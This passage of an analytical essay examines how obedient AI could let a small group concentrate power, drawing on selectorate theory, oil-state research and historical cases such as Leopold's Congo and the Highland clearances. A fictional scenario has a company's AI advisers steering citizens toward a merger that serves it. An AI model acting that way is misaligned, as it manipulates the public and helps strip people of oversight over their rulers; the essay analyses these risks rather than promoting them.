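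The speed of AI-driven change makes this worse. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview, writes that the most important political question may be whether elections "continue to matter at all". Hadshar worries that courts, legislatures and elections evolved over centuries to work at human speed. If AI brought a decade's worth of change every year, a government elected every four years would face voters only once per forty years' worth of change. Most of its decisions would be too old to reverse by the time anyone could punish it.

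Hadshar illustrates the route with a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 the US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. A few years later the president wants to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but the council's economic models predict that this would let China overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger are told it serves the national interest, because the advisers are usually less advanced versions of the same companies' models. All of this happens without anyone obviously breaking the law or cancelling an election.

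The story depends on voters never wanting anything that the group would refuse them. Suppose a candidate promised to break up the merged company and won. If the group complied, its power had depended on consent all along. If it refused, it would have to use force, or at least know that the police would not enforce the new law against it. So the route without a coup probably ends in a test of who commands the machines, unless the group can influence people's beliefs well enough to prevent one. Until that test, voters could still reverse the arrangement, so it would fall short of the extreme concentration that Stead and Hobbs define.

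### How likely this is

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. This pseudonymous author posted the estimate on the forum LessWrong in late November, with a link to Forethought's newsletter. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so it applies to a world with obedient AI. Someone who gave the first assumption an 80% chance and the second 50% would get about 9% for both assumptions holding and power ending up in so few hands.

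Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who allies with a leading AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8%. nonplus argues that their main obstacle is their own government, which could notice a company's growing power and step in.

These figures rest almost entirely on the author's judgement. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and the method as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates about smaller questions. Splitting a large question into smaller ones can make a forecaster more consistent, but it adds no observations and can magnify small differences of opinion. If a takeover required four things to go wrong, each with a 70% chance, the total would be 24%. With 60% for each it would be 13%, and with 80% it would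 be 41%. Forecasters have no record of past cases to help them choose between these numbers. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because anyone can examine the reason behind it.

### Governments, rivals and the law

Governments have armies, and soldiers can occupy a company's offices and data centres. A chief executive who planned a coup would have to hide it or move faster than officials could react. But a government that can seize a company's AI can also use it, so a stronger government lowers the risk from executives and raises the risk from heads of government. It offers no protection against executives and heads of government working together.

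Rivals with AI of their own might hold back a would-be ruler, but only in areas they can affect. Hadshar allows that runaway progress might not happen, that more companies might reach the frontier, and that ordinary people might get models nearly as good as anyone's, in which case no group would have a decisive lead. But if one company's model runs the army, a competitor's excellent chatbot can't stop the army from firing. Rival countries can prevent one ruler from dominating the world, but the Soviet Union's powerful rivals did little for the people under its rule for decades. A world divided among a dozen leaders would still fall under nonplus's limit of 25.

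The most promising answer is to build AI that obeys the law rather than a person. Such AI would not be obedient in the sense used here, since it would refuse some of what its controller wanted. Its refusals might even be more effective than soldiers' refusals, because every copy would refuse the same orders. When General Xu refused, the Chinese leadership could replace him because other generals were willing.

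However, people can disagree about what the law requires, and in Moscow in 1991 both sides claimed to be following it. The Soviet constitution let the vice-president, Yanayev, take over if the president could not carry out his duties. Yanayev's claim to power was false only because Gorbachev was well, and Gorbachev could not easily say so because the committee had cut off his telephone. An AI that followed the law but got its facts from the committee might have stormed the parliament, believing this was lawful. It would have needed a rule such as never using force on its own country's citizens until a court and the legislature had both confirmed the order. Whoever could retrain the AI could also delete the rule, so several independent bodies would need to share control over its training.

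A government would also have to agree to buy such a system. In early 2026 the US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Defence officials replied that the law already covered these matters and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations. When Anthropic refused to drop these exceptions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

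The department had not asked for an AI loyal to the president, and its objection to a company's veto is reasonable, since nobody elected Anthropic's directors. But "any lawful purpose" lets the government's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and by the time a court disagrees, a machine may have already carried out the order. Human soldiers and analysts who thought an order was wrong could hesitate, leak it or resign, whatever the lawyers had told them. The dispute shows a government using its power against a company that refused it, which fits nonplus's view that executives would have trouble getting past the state. But it is one case under one administration, and it doesn't show how officials would treat a system that answered to the courts instead of to its maker.

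## Dependence on other people as a restraint on rulers

Soldiers who hold back during a coup restrain a ruler for a few hours or days. Rulers also depend on people from year to year, for taxes, work, military service and ordinary obedience. This dependence may be much of the reason governments treat their citizens decently. If so, AI could lead governments to treat people worse by making rulers less dependent on them, even without a coup or a change in the rulers' character.

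The argument behind what Stead and Hobbs call human redundancy is that rulers treat people well because they need them. Obedient AI would end most of that need, so rulers would treat people worse. On this argument, power would corrupt a ruler's conduct only by removing the penalties that Creighton thought kept rulers in check.

It is plausible that rulers treat people well when they need their willing cooperation, but needing people is not enough. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and treated them terribly. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what the ruler needs and if forcing it out of them would be harder than pleasing them. Unlike most slaves under guard, a programmer who can resign is in that position.

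### How many supporters a ruler needs

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues built a general theory on this idea in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders want first to stay in office and then to have as much money as possible to spend as they like. They can buy support with public goods, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, such as cash or a licence to take bribes, which go only to supporters.

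Suppose a ruler has 100 million to spend in a country of ten million people. He could spend it all on clean water for everyone, worth 50 to each person, or divide it among his winning coalition, the supporters he needs to stay in power. The two options are worth the same to each supporter if he needs 2 million of them. If he needs 3 million, each would get only about 33 in cash, so they would prefer the water. If he needs 1,000, each would get 100,000, so they would prefer the cash. The water would be worth 500 million to the country, five times its cost, but the ruler would have little reason to provide it because almost none of the people who would drink it could help or hurt him.

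This calculation does not depend on the ruler's character. A kind ruler with 1,000 supporters might build the waterworks anyway, but a rival could then offer those supporters 100,000 each to switch sides.

The ruler with 1,000 supporters can also keep most of the money. A rival can offer them a lot now but can't credibly promise to keep them on, because once in office he will prefer people he trusts. In the version of the model in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008), a supporter who defects has a chance of staying in the new coalition equal to the coalition's size divided by the selectorate's. If all ten million people belong to the selectorate on paper, that chance is 1 in 10,000. To a supporter who values next year's money at 90% of this year's, a rival's single payment of 100,000 is worth the same as 10,000 every year. So the ruler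 can retain his supporters for a little over 10 million a year and keep nearly 90 million for himself.

Taxes give even this ruler a reason to care about everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write a government's revenue as R + N × r × f(g). R is money that arrives whether or not citizens work, such as oil income or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces when the government provides public goods g. If clean water keeps workers healthy and so raises tax receipts by 12 per person, a waterworks that costs 100 million brings in 120 million, and the ruler with 1,000 supporters will build it out of greed. If AI did the work, healthier citizens would add nothing to tax receipts, and he would drop the plan.

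AI could therefore weaken both reasons for building the waterworks. Replacing workers would remove the extra tax, and replacing soldiers and officials would shrink the winning coalition, perhaps to nobody but the ruler. In that extreme case the theory no longer predicts what the ruler will do, because he can spend whatever he doesn't need for staying in power as he likes. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), the transcript of a talk by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, describes possible uses ranging from civic-minded projects to a Swiss bank account. How the ruler treats people he no longer needs would then depend on what he wants, so anyone who predicts harm has to add a claim about that.

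### Whether coalition size explains how rulers behave

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues tested the theory on many measures of government and welfare, and reported that coalition size mattered even after they allowed for how democratic each country was. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in the method. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies (the two measures have a correlation of about 0.8), so a fair test can't attribute the effect they share to either one alone. The original tests attributed all of it to coalition size, which amounts to leaving democracy out. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 28 of 70 results stopped being statistically significant and five more reversed direction. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues had claimed that people in countries with the largest coalitions live 13.5 years longer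 than people in countries with the smallest. Clarke and Stone found this estimate more than four times too large, so the corrected difference is about three years.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests that did not use it. In these tests, coalition size predicted 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits in the expected direction, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

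New tests don't settle whether researchers can measure a winning coalition at all. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson (2015) question whether the idea makes sense in dictatorships without working rules for replacing leaders. Researchers estimate coalition size from standard ratings of democracy, which can hardly show how many generals a particular dictator has to please.

Both sides of this dispute accept that people generally fare better in democracies, but they disagree about why. If leaders behave well because they need many supporters, automating the army and the civil service with AI would undo much of the benefit. If a free press or a habit of obeying courts matters more, the benefit might last as long as those do. No ruler in the data had machines instead of supporters, so applying the theory to AI goes well beyond the evidence.

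A more recent result makes it harder to tell whether a ruler's character has changed. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, finds that leaders with coalitions of the same size spend less on loyalty and provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in power. In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita attributes this to supporters who have survived several purges feeling safer and settling for less. Someone watching such a ruler grow greedier each year might well conclude that power had spoiled him, because removing a penalty should change conduct at once. But conduct will also worsen slowly if the penalty weakens slowly.

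### The vote as a concession

Rulers sometimes give up power to people outside the winning coalition. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that the rich extend the vote to the poor to prevent a revolution, because the poor would have no reason to trust a lesser promise.

Suppose a successful revolt would be worth 4 a year to a poor family, and the rich can afford to give each family at most 10 a year. The poor can organise a revolt only about one year in ten, when a lost war or a bad harvest has weakened the government. In such a year the rich promise to pay 10 every year from then on. But the poor can enforce the promise only in years when they could revolt, so after the first payment they would get about 1 a year on average. They would do better to revolt. If the rich grant them the vote instead, a poor majority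 can set taxes in quiet years too. Even if that brings each family only 6 a year, the poor will prefer it to a revolt, and the rich will prefer it to losing everything.

In Belgium, for example, parliament rejected votes for all men in April 1893. A general strike followed, and within days parliament passed a version that gave extra votes to property owners and educated men. The number of voters rose from about 137,000 to nearly 1.4 million.

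Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single bloc whose revolts the model does not explain, although a ruler might buy off some of them. They also think the ruler's response depends on the source of his money. Free speech and free assembly help people organise against the government, but they also make a country more productive. Suppressing them therefore reduces the income of a ruler who relies on taxes much more than that of one who relies on oil or foreign aid. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's statistical tests, governments with oil or aid income responded to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while those without it provided more public goods and became more democratic.

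On either account, a government with obedient machines would have little reason to make concessions. If a robotic army could defeat any revolt, the poor would never be strong enough to demand the vote. If AI also supplied the revenue, the government would lose little by suppressing free speech. In countries where people already vote, those who wanted to abolish elections would risk less by trying.

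### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II, the king during the Belgian strike, reigned from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 he also personally ruled the Congo Free State, which was more than seventy times the size of Belgium. During his reign Belgium banned industrial work by children under twelve and widened the vote. In the Congo his agents forced villagers to gather ivory and wild rubber, and earned commissions on what came in. Soldiers took women hostage until the men delivered enough, and killed people who fell short. Officers demanded a severed hand for every bullet spent, as proof that nobody had wasted it, and some soldiers cut hands off living people to make up the count.

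Bueno de Mesquita argues in *Dateline Congo* that Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo differently because he had to keep many people happy in Belgium and few in the Congo. The subtitle of his *Leopold II and the selectorate* (2007) presents this as an alternative to a racial explanation.

Comparing Leopold's rule in Belgium with his rule in the Congo is useful because he ruled both at the same time, so a change in his character can't explain the difference. But almost everything else differed. Belgian ministers and members of parliament made the laws in Belgium, and Leopold had limited power to stop them, so the reforms there are weak evidence of how he chose to treat people whose support he needed. A single case also can't rule out racism. If Leopold and his agents thought African lives worth less, they would have behaved worse in the Congo however many supporters he needed. In the neighbouring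 French Congo, companies with similar concessions committed similar atrocities under a republic in which millions of men could vote. The government's dependence on voters at home didn't protect Africans who couldn't vote. Voters in a country that controlled powerful AI might likewise benefit from it while foreigners suffered.

Leopold also needed the Congolese to gather rubber, but he didn't need their consent because soldiers could force them to do it. The Congo shows how badly an unchecked ruler can treat people whose labour he wants. A holder of AI whose machines did the work would have no reason to force anyone to work. If he wanted nothing else from people, he would be more likely to neglect them, or to clear them off land he had a use for.

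Nobody knows how many people the regime killed. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) made the figure of ten million famous. LitCharts' study guide to the book mentions a 1919 estimate by Belgian officials that the population had fallen by half. If about ten million people remained in the 1920s, a fall by half means a loss of about ten million. The historian Jan Vansina also estimated a fall of half, between 1880 and 1920. But nobody had counted the population in 1885. Lenz, a fact-checking site, quotes an account that favours the estimates of Jean-Paul Sanderson, who puts the starting population between 10.5 and 15 million and the fall between half a million and five million. All these figures measure the fall in population, which includes deaths from disease and births that never happened. Hochschild thought that the word genocide did not strictly apply, and *The Crime of the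 Congo* (2023) describes a continuing debate over this.

Even Leopold depended on some people outside the Congo. He had borrowed from the Belgian state, and other governments had to recognise his claim to the territory. Missionaries and campaigners such as the journalist E. D. Morel publicised the atrocities, foreign governments put pressure on Belgium, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament took the colony from him. A holder who needed neither loans nor recognition could ignore such a campaign.

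### What oil has done to governments

Oil states provide many more cases for testing whether dependence restrains rulers. A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue and hardly needs to tax its citizens, so its ruler gains little from their being healthy or skilled. If dependence restrains rulers, rentier states should treat their people worse than other states do.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Allowing for income and other differences, he found that countries which relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He thought oil let governments buy off the public with low taxes and generous spending, and pay for stronger security forces. He also thought it let countries grow rich without the education and industrial jobs that lead people to demand a say in government.

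Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A badly governed country may fail to build other industries and so come to rely on oil, in which case the bad government came first. To account for this, they compared each country with its own past, going back as far as 1800, and found no sign that growing oil income made countries less democratic in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found that oil had held back democracy since then. If they are right, oil harms democracy mainly when the ruler controls the income.

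Equatorial Guinea and Norway both live largely on oil and gas. In the early 2020s, Norway produced roughly $90,000 per person a year and Equatorial Guinea roughly $7,000. About two in every thousand Norwegian children died before the age of five, compared with more than seventy in Equatorial Guinea. Low income can't fully explain the difference, because around 2008, near the height of the oil boom, Equatorial Guinea produced about $20,000 per person and over a hundred children in every thousand still died before they were five. But much of the gap is older than the oil. Norway was already a prosperous democracy when it found oil in 1969, while Equatorial Guinea, well before its oil money arrived, had come through a dictatorship that killed or drove abroad perhaps a third of the population.

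Oman is a better comparison because between 1995 and 2014 it had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, a little over $8,000 a year, and each country had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), the source of these figures, attributes the difference to the threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in Dhofar province, and he spent heavily on the public partly to keep the rest of the country from joining it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* lists Oman among rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is very hard to reconcile with these numbers.

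A ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may still look after them if he fears them. Rulers of oil states mostly still have reason to fear their people, because they rely on human soldiers and a rebellion can succeed. A ruler with obedient machines might neither need his people's taxes nor fear a rebellion.

### Extending the argument to AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the rentier argument to AI, and to companies as well as governments. Technology companies pay high salaries and provide free meals because programmers can leave for a competitor, and governments build schools because educated citizens pay more tax. If AI did the work more cheaply, neither investment would bring a financial return, even if parents still preferred human teachers.

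Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to pay a larger share, other governments would become more like these two. But Norway treats its citizens very well, so a government's revenue sources show how free it is to neglect people, not whether it will.

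They see two ways out. A country can have institutions strong enough to share the income, as Norway did, or it can keep an economy that needs many people's work. In Oman, rulers share the income because they fear revolt. They reject this third way because rulers who give in under threat can take back what they gave, and AI surveillance and drones could remove the threat.

One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on the forum LessWrong that it gives too much weight to slow economic forces. The reader thought people would be more likely to lose control of their governments through a coup or AI propaganda than through losing their economic importance. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks. This is plausible, since a general strike would achieve nothing in a country where machines did the work. On this account, though, the economic change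 matters mainly because it makes coups easier, so controls on military AI might do more good than efforts to keep people employed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply because institutions need human workers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. States paid for mass education partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and the paper credits such investment with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

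They think this dependence on people could disappear without anyone planning it. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that relied on human analysts would fall behind its rivals. Laws might become so complicated that nobody could follow them without an AI's help. In the end there might be no holder of power, only institutions that nobody steered. People would be just as badly placed if holders did remain, because in both cases institutions would no longer need them.

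Kulveit and colleagues also explain why a basic income might not restore people's influence. A government funded by its citizens' taxes depends on them. If it instead collects the profits of AI and hands them out, its citizens depend on it and have to worry about offending it. A basic income could still be a good idea, since people would need something to live on, but they would need some separate means of defending it.

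### Where the comparison with oil fails

Oil rulers have always depended on foreign customers, engineers to run the wells and soldiers to guard them, and many also need a foreign protector. Oil also runs out or loses its value, which is one reason Saudi Arabia has been trying to build other industries and has brought more women into work. Someone who controlled AI that could run its own power stations and repair its own machines would lack these reasons to invest in people, so the comparison with oil understates the danger in this respect.

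The comparison with oil probably overstates the danger in other respects. Some of the damage economists attribute to oil comes from swings in its price, and from exports that push up the currency until other industries can't compete. Neither has much to do with whether a ruler needs his people. AI would make schools and hospitals much cheaper to provide, whereas oil only helps to pay for them. Even a ruler who cared very little about his people might provide them if they cost him almost nothing, though how much he would share is a separate question.

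Oil income also tends to reach governments directly, since most of them own their countries' underground resources. AI income would go first to companies, and a government would have to be strong enough to tax it. The two countries leading in AI also differ greatly. China is already a one-party state, while the United States was a democracy long before the AI industry existed, which makes it more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea when they discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. However, this evidence, like the rarity of coups in mature democracies, comes from countries that still relied on human soldiers and officials.

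Governments also look after people who don't work for them. Retired people do little paid work and almost never fight, yet rich democracies spend about 8% of national income on their public pensions. They keep doing so partly because retired people vote in large numbers and partly because most workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI did everyone's work and fighting, nobody would have working relatives to support them, and people's claim on the government would rest much more heavily on their votes.

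## Historical elites who stopped needing their people or left public life

Some landowners no longer wanted the work of the thousands of people living on their estates. Other elites still lived off people's work but stopped living among them or doing much for them. Writers who worry about detached elites often treat these situations as one, though the two had different causes and outcomes.

An elite stops needing people when it can do without their work, taxes, fighting and consent. It withdraws from them when it gives up the duties, places and institutions they used to share, and it can do this while depending on them as much as ever. A Highland landlord in 1830 who had let his hills to a sheep farmer would have lost almost nothing if his former tenants on the coast had stopped work for a month. But if ordinary people in France had stopped work for a month in 1780, a duke at Versailles would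 have had no bread, and soon no income.

Working horses are the clearest example of a population that was no longer needed. The historian Peter Turchin cites figures showing that the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, as cars and tractors replaced them. He points out that horses had no social power and did not rebel. People can rebel, emigrate, vote or embarrass their landlords in the newspapers, so what happened to them when they were no longer needed also depended on how far they could still do these things.

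### From armed followers to sheep

In the Scottish Highlands before the mid-eighteenth century, a chief's standing depended largely on how many men would fight for him. He let land to senior members of his clan, called tacksmen, who sublet it to small tenants. Many tenants believed that belonging to the clan gave them a lasting right to its land, though few had anything in writing.

Many clans joined the Jacobite rising of 1745, which aimed to put the exiled Stuart family back on the British throne. Government troops defeated them at Culloden in April 1746. Parliament then disarmed the Highlands and abolished the chiefs' private courts, after which a chief had little use for armed followers at home.

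But he could still gain influence and officers' commissions by supplying them to the British army. Richards (2007), in *Debating the Highland Clearances*, describes recruitment between 1756 and 1799 as exceptionally successful, and says it relied on a fiction, maintained by the government and the landlords, that the old bond between land and service still existed. Some landlords used threats. In 1794 Alexander Macdonell of Glengarry wrote that he would evict any small tenant who refused to enlist.

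On the west coast and the islands, landlords also needed people to make kelp, an ash that soap and glass makers bought. Tenants made it by gathering and burning seaweed, and most of the profit went to the landlords, who owned the shore. The landlords encouraged people to settle densely along the coast. The historian James Hunter argued in *The Making of the Crofting Community* (1976) that they kept the plots too small to live on, so that tenants would have to make kelp to pay their rent.

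An invented example shows how much a landlord's need for tenants could depend on kelp. Suppose 200 families each pay £2 a year in rent and make a ton of kelp, on which the landlord clears £8. Together they bring him £2,000 a year, so he turns down a sheep farmer who offers £1,000 for the land without the people. Then the price of kelp falls until he clears nothing on it. The families now bring in £400 at best, and less in a bad year, when he may have to buy them food. The sheep farmer's offer is now at least two and a half times what the tenants bring in. Actual kelp prices collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, and incoming sheep farmers could often pay two or three times the old rent.

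Landlords changed their minds about emigration at about the same time. According to Richards, practically all of them opposed it until about 1813, because it took away workers, rents and recruits. They complained to the government, which in 1803 imposed standards on emigrant ships that raised fares beyond what many families could afford. By 1826 Highland landowners were telling a parliamentary committee that emigration was the only feasible answer to poverty on their estates, and some later paid their tenants' fares.

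Sheep replaced people and cattle on much of the best land. Argyll had almost no commercial sheep in 1760, 278,000 in 1800 and 827,000 in 1855. By about 1840, large sheep farms covered 85% of Sutherland and about 60% of Inverness-shire.

The reversal over emigration is good evidence that incentives changed, because the value of a tenant's labour fell within a few years and a whole class of landowners is unlikely to have become crueller that quickly. But the old ties between chiefs and tenants had been weakening for much longer. The historian Allan Macinnes, whom Richards discusses, argues that chiefs had been turning into commercial landlords since well before Culloden. As early as 1669, the Earl of Argyll and his son removed sixty small tenants from some of the islands without giving them anywhere to go. If the chiefs of 1815 had still felt bound to their tenants, they might have accepted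 lower incomes for longer when kelp prices fell.

### The Sutherland clearances

The largest and most notorious evictions took place on the Sutherland estate, which covered more than a million acres in the far north of Scotland. It belonged to Elizabeth, Countess of Sutherland, whose English husband, the Marquis of Stafford, was one of the richest men in Britain. Between about 1807 and 1821 their managers moved most of the estate's 15,000 people out of the inland valleys and rented the land out as sheep farms. They gave the tenants small plots on the coast and expected them to take up fishing.

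In 1799, angry that tenants would not join her regiment, the countess wrote that those who refused no longer had "any advantage over sheep or any useful animal". David Craig quotes the remark in *Set Adrift upon the World*, a London Review of Books review of Hunter's later book on Sutherland. She wrote it before the great clearances, while she still wanted soldiers, so it is hard to attribute the remark to her no longer needing people. She seems to have valued them for their usefulness all along.

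In 1814 Patrick Sellar, one of the managers, was evicting tenants from land in the valley of Strathnaver that he was about to use for his own sheep farm. His men pulled down houses and burned the roof timbers so that nobody could move back in. They set fire to one house while Margaret MacKay, the tenant's bedridden mother-in-law, was still inside. Her daughter carried her to an outhouse, where MacKay died six days later.

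A local judge, Robert MacKid, collected evidence against Sellar, who stood trial in Inverness in April 1816 for culpable homicide and fire-raising. The trial judge had been a partner in a law firm that did a great deal of work for the estate, and the jury acquitted Sellar unanimously. Sellar then sued MacKid. In September 1817 MacKid signed a letter that withdrew his accusations as gross exaggerations, offered to pay Sellar's costs and mentioned that he had resigned his post. The next day Sellar told a friend he had found "the miserable man" close to ruin, with nine or ten young children.

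MacKid's letter is poor evidence that the accusations were false, since he wrote it to stop a lawsuit that was ruining him. He was also a poor witness against Sellar, who had once caught him poaching. Historians still disagree about how violent the clearances were. Richards thinks it difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a single death directly attributable to the evictors. Craig's account of MacKay's death is compatible with this only if "directly" excludes a sick woman who died a few days after men burned down her house. Nobody can show that she would otherwise have lived, but the men could not have known that she would survive the fire.

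The managers explained their thinking in letters, some of which Richards prints. In 1817 Sellar wrote that the interior had too many people and that Thomas Malthus, the economist who held that population tends to outrun food, had explained why. He proposed giving each family free passage to Nova Scotia and a hundred acres, rent-free for fifty years. James Loch, who directed the estate's policy, assured the countess that nothing would be rushed, and the people due to move in 1819 got a rent-free year in which they could use both their old land and their new plots. Francis Suther, Sellar's successor, was confident that they could feed themselves from the sea, and wrote that if they starved for want of effort, "they deserve to suffer".

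The coastal economy did less well than the planners had hoped. Sutherland kept its population for a decade or more, then lost people like the rest of the Highlands. Eviction may not have been the only cause of poverty. Angus MacKay, whose family lost their home in Strathnaver in 1814, told a royal commission in 1883 that people in the valley had lacked nothing and had plenty of meat, fish, butter and milk. But in February 1817 leading residents of Kildonan, a nearby parish not yet fully cleared, begged the estate for help because many people there were about to starve. That year was exceptionally bad, and MacKay was recalling his childhood nearly seventy years later.

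### Whether the landlords had a choice

Hunter says that landlords destroyed communities to pay for the fashionable way of life they had adopted, and that only government intervention could have stopped them. Michael Fry, in work published in 2005, argued that writers had absurdly exaggerated the clearances. He pointed out that the population of the Highlands kept rising during them, as it did until 1851. That is true of the region as a whole, but Richards explains that the total does not show the large movements of people from the interior to the coast. Richards sees the landlords as intermediaries between industrial Britain's demand for wool and a region that could not feed its growing population. He adds that nobody knows how many people they evicted.

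The fate of kinder landlords supports the argument from necessity. Dr John Mackenzie, who helped to run the Gairloch estate on the west coast, tried to make small farms pay by introducing intensive Belgian methods. His biographer estimated that the family could have at least doubled its income by replacing hundreds of tenants with three or four sheep farmers. The family refused, and the estate fell into financial trouble. David Stewart of Garth, a soldier and writer, urged other landlords in 1819 to keep their people. Five years later he was urging his own tenants to emigrate, and he died with his estates bankrupt, even though profits from Caribbean slave plantations had been supporting them.

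Lord Dunmore, who owned Harris in the Hebrides, had few options. He had spent heavily on food for his tenants in the famine of 1836–7. His one profitable tenant, a sheep farmer, then refused to renew his lease unless he got the land at Borve, where many small tenants lived. Dunmore offered those tenants free passage to Canada, cancelled their arrears and promised a fair price for their cattle. When they refused to go, his agents called in troops.

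Lord Stafford could not have blamed poverty for the clearances in Sutherland. Loch told the House of Commons in 1845 that the family had taken no rent out of Sutherland between 1811 and 1833 and had put more than £60,000 into it. If so, the clearances there were not a quick way to make money, though they raised the value of the land. The family and its advisers probably went ahead because they believed in the plan, looked down on the people it affected and didn't need their agreement. The holders of AI would probably resemble Stafford more than Dunmore, because they would be rich enough to leave people where they were but free to move them for what they took to be those people's own good.

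Landlords faced consequences for the clearances late and unevenly. Many lost their estates after 1815 because of falling prices and their own spending, and some who had evicted nobody also went bankrupt. By 1855 newspaper reports had made mass evictions too embarrassing for most landlords. Tenants gained legal protection only in the 1880s, after those on Skye had refused to pay rent and fought the police, and after Parliament had given many of them the vote. In 1886 Parliament gave small tenants, known as crofters, secure tenure and fair rents. That year the tenants' candidate, Angus Sutherland, won the parliamentary seat for the county of Sutherland, which the Duke of Sutherland's heir had held. The local-history site Glen Discovery reports that he was the grandson of a man who had sailed for Canada in 1815.

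So the crofters regained some power, although nobody needed their work any more than before. They had votes, sympathetic newspapers and a government in London that could overrule the landlords. None of this helped the thousands who had already left, and the population went on falling.

### Native Americans, whose land was wanted more than their labour

In North America, colonists at first needed Native people as hunters for the fur trade and as allies in war. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes the region around the Great Lakes between 1650 and 1815, where neither Europeans nor Native peoples could dictate to the other, so they had to work out common customs for trade, marriage and making amends after a killing. White argues that this ended when Native peoples lost the power to make white people deal with them under these customs.

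Farmers and planters wanted Native American land more than they wanted the people living on it. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. The Cherokee in Georgia had a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour, but the state ignored the ruling. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee west, and perhaps 4,000 died in the camps or on the journey.

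Settlers elected the governments that took the land, so the people responsible were not a narrow elite. Where settlers did want Native labour, they treated Native people no better. In California after 1850, state law let them force Native people to work while militias killed others, much as in Leopold's Congo. The Cherokee had no one willing to enforce the law on their behalf.

In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land.

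### Tocqueville and the French nobility

The French nobility of the eighteenth century still needed peasants, but according to Alexis de Tocqueville, a politician and historian from a noble family, the peasants no longer needed the nobles. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) he asked why French peasants hated feudal dues more than German peasants did, even though the dues in France were lighter and many Germans were still serfs.

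His answer was that a medieval lord had taken a great deal from his peasants but had also kept order, judged disputes and helped them through bad harvests. By the eighteenth century, royal officials called intendants ran the provinces, and a village that wanted its church roof mended applied to them. The lords had lost most of their duties but kept their privileges. They did not pay the *taille*, the main direct tax. They collected a fee when land changed hands, could make peasants use the lord's mill, and could let their pigeons and game eat the peasants' crops.

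Tocqueville thought that the richer nobles had also physically left. They lived in Paris or at court while their stewards collected the money. Most of those who stayed were too poor to go, and he accused them of a kind of absenteeism of the heart, since they lived beside the peasants like creditors. He blamed the kings more than the nobles, because a noble at court could not lead his province. In Anjou, in the west, an intendant complained that the gentry preferred living with their peasants to attending the king. Tocqueville noted that peasants and nobles in this region later fought together against the Revolution, though conscription and the treatment of priests also had much to do with that revolt.

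In Tocqueville's account, the French nobles had grown gentler. In the 1780s they talked openly about how unjustly the poor were treated, as though the poor could not hear them. Their ties to the poor had lapsed, so they no longer knew what their neighbours thought.

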